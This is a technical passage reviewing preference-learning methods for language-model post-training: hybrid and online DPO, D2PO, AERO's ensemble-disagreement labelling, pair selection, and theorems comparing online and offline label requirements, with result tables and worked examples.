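| Method | Labels before training | Labels during training | Similar prompts | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid DPO | 25,000 | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

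Fresh outputs with a frozen reward model raised the score by 0.44 on similar prompts. Collecting two-thirds of the labels during training raised it by another 0.08. On similar prompts, GPT-4 preferred hybrid DPO to offline DPO 65% of the time and multi-step RSO to offline DPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half. On different prompts, the figures were 59% and 60%. Each percentage is based on only 100 prompts.

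New judgments may not explain all of the difference between multi-step RSO and hybrid DPO, since the training procedures differ too. Hybrid DPO's outputs were also longer, at 263 tokens on average compared with 240, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of its reward. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer with a large and relevant set of labels can get most of the improvement without collecting new ones. By contrast, the early labels for the Pong agent and for the first-round policies in the study of iterated RLHF were either uninformative or very few.

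### Letting a model label the easy cases

In the 2017 experiments, a person could compare two short clips in a few seconds, so 5,000 labels took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparing two long answers takes far longer, so several methods try to get more use out of each human label.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collect preferences on fresh outputs during training and use each one to train both the policy, with DPO, and a separate reward model. The reward model then labels many more outputs for training the policy. With the same number of collected preferences, this gave better outputs than DPO alone on a range of tasks, including a realistic chat setting. The extra labels helped DPO more than they helped PPO. Keeping the reward model separate from the policy also helped, which fits the evidence that DPO's implicit reward model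 performs poorly on new wording.

AERO, a later method, adds a rule for deciding which prompts need an outside label. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, describe a loop in which the policy writes 20 outputs for each prompt and every member of an ensemble of reward models votes for its favourite. (The lead authors of D2PO and AERO are different people.) The method measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

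$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of votes for output $j$. If ten reward models all choose the same summary, the entropy is 0. If their votes split 5, 3 and 2, it is 1.03. In each batch, AERO finds the cutoff that best separates prompts with high disagreement from those with low disagreement. It sends the first group to the *oracle*, which stands for the human labeller, and lets the ensemble label the second.

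The two groups also get different kinds of pairs. For the ensemble, AERO picks the pair whose winner the ensemble predicts most confidently. For the oracle, it pairs the output that one randomly chosen reward model scores highest with the competing output on which the ensemble disagrees most. It excludes pairs for which the individual reward models predict near-even odds.

Toss-ups are excluded because a label helps to choose between reward models only when their predictions differ. Suppose that every reward model gives summary A a 50% chance of beating summary B. Whatever the labeller answers, no reward model gains support over another. If half of the models instead give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

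Oracle labels train both the policy and the reward models. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because reward models trained on their own labels would gradually reinforce their errors.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which sent every pair to the oracle, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose pairs. The percentages are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 at the end of training, followed by the number of oracle labels:

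| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model, so its main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. The results for the 8B model come from a single run.

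AERO's benefit doesn't come only from sending fewer prompts to the oracle. In a control experiment with the Llama 1B model, the researchers sent the same proportion of prompts but chose them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared.

Like other ensemble methods, AERO can't detect an error that all its reward models share. It would count a prompt that led to such an error as easy, and the labeller would never see it. Sending people a small random share of the easy prompts would catch some of these errors. Selecting by disagreement can also do worse than selecting at random, as Christiano and colleagues found in some tasks when they chose the clips on which an ensemble's predictions varied most.

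In all of AERO's experiments, the oracle was a reward model with no random error. People would be less consistent and slower. AERO needs roughly 60 oracle labels before each of its 300 to 500 updates, so either a human team would have to label as fast as training runs, or the developer would have to collect larger batches less often. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with human feedback to future work. They also don't cover live applications that learn continually from users, such as commercial systems that ask people to compare two responses.

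### Choosing pairs before training

A developer who has to order all the labels in advance can still choose the pairs carefully. Twenty outputs for one prompt form 190 possible pairs, and generating the outputs costs much less than having people compare them. Han, Goyal and Ma ask in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) which of these pairs to label when DPO will produce the final policy.

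They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far that policy falls short of the best one. The choice of pairs affects both bounds only through a single matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the parameters that affect the policy's quality. A developer can therefore choose pairs by optimizing that matrix before buying any labels. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, this method consistently needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

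These are still judgments of the starting model's outputs, so the method, like reweighting, can't cover outputs that appear only during training.

### What the theorems assume about labels

Several theorems show that online preference learning needs fewer labels than offline learning. Whether these results support training without fresh human judgments depends on where the labels for new outputs come from.

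Xiong and colleagues analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an output. In each round, two policies each write an output for every prompt, and each pair of outputs gets a new preference label drawn from the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. One policy is the best guess so far. The other, called the enhancer, is chosen to produce outputs that would make the comparison informative.

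The uncertainty about a comparison depends on the difference $z$ between the two outputs' features and on all the differences $z_i$ that people have already judged:

$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

Take two features, length and accuracy, with $\lambda = 1$. Suppose people have judged 99 pairs that differed by one unit in length and not at all in accuracy. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in accuracy, by one unit, so the enhancer should produce a pair that differs in accuracy. One label on that pair lowers its uncertainty to 0.71. With $d$ features, the learner can encounter only a limited number of very uncertain comparisons before its uncertainty is low in every direction.

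With this kind of exploration, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the range of the rewards. The original dataset needn't cover the best policy's outputs at all. A simpler version, in which the starting model generates the second output, needs good coverage from the original data. Both results assume new human labels in every round. Without them, $\Sigma$ would never change, however many outputs the policies generated.

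*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large advantage doesn't require deliberate exploration. The first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best one. The new policy's outputs better represent the best policy's, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

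Let $C$ measure how badly a policy at the starting distance $R$ can cover the best policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, offline learning needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, while online DPO needs

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

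With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this comes to about 25,000 labels offline and 3,000 online.

Here, too, every batch needs labels that follow people's true preferences. Kim and colleagues say the policy would otherwise converge to the preferences of whatever source supplied the labels. But the labels don't have to arrive continuously. Two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a carefully designed set of outputs that the developer prepares in advance.

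The same paper has a separate theorem for a frozen reward model. The policy writes fresh outputs, and training fits its log-ratios to the differences between the reward model's scores. This converges faster than online DPO because exact scores contain less noise than individual preferences. But the guaranteed error can't fall below the reward model's own error:

| Theorem | Who judges the fresh outputs | What limits the final policy |
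|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, offline | No fresh outputs | Coverage of the original dataset |
| Xiong and colleagues, starting model as second writer | People, every round | Number of labels and coverage of the original dataset |
| Xiong and colleagues, with exploration | People, every round | Number of labels |
| Kim and colleagues, online DPO | People, every round | Number of labels |
| Kim and colleagues, frozen reward model | The reward model | The reward model's error |

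The theorems about online labelling therefore don't show that fresh outputs alone are enough. The last theorem shows that fresh outputs, without new judgments, can quickly get the policy to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

Kim and colleagues' experiments also used frozen reward models to label the outputs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 32.0% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of online DPO raised this to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. The coverage argument predicts this steady improvement, but because the reward models never changed, it is evidence for the effect of new outputs and not for the effect of asking people again.
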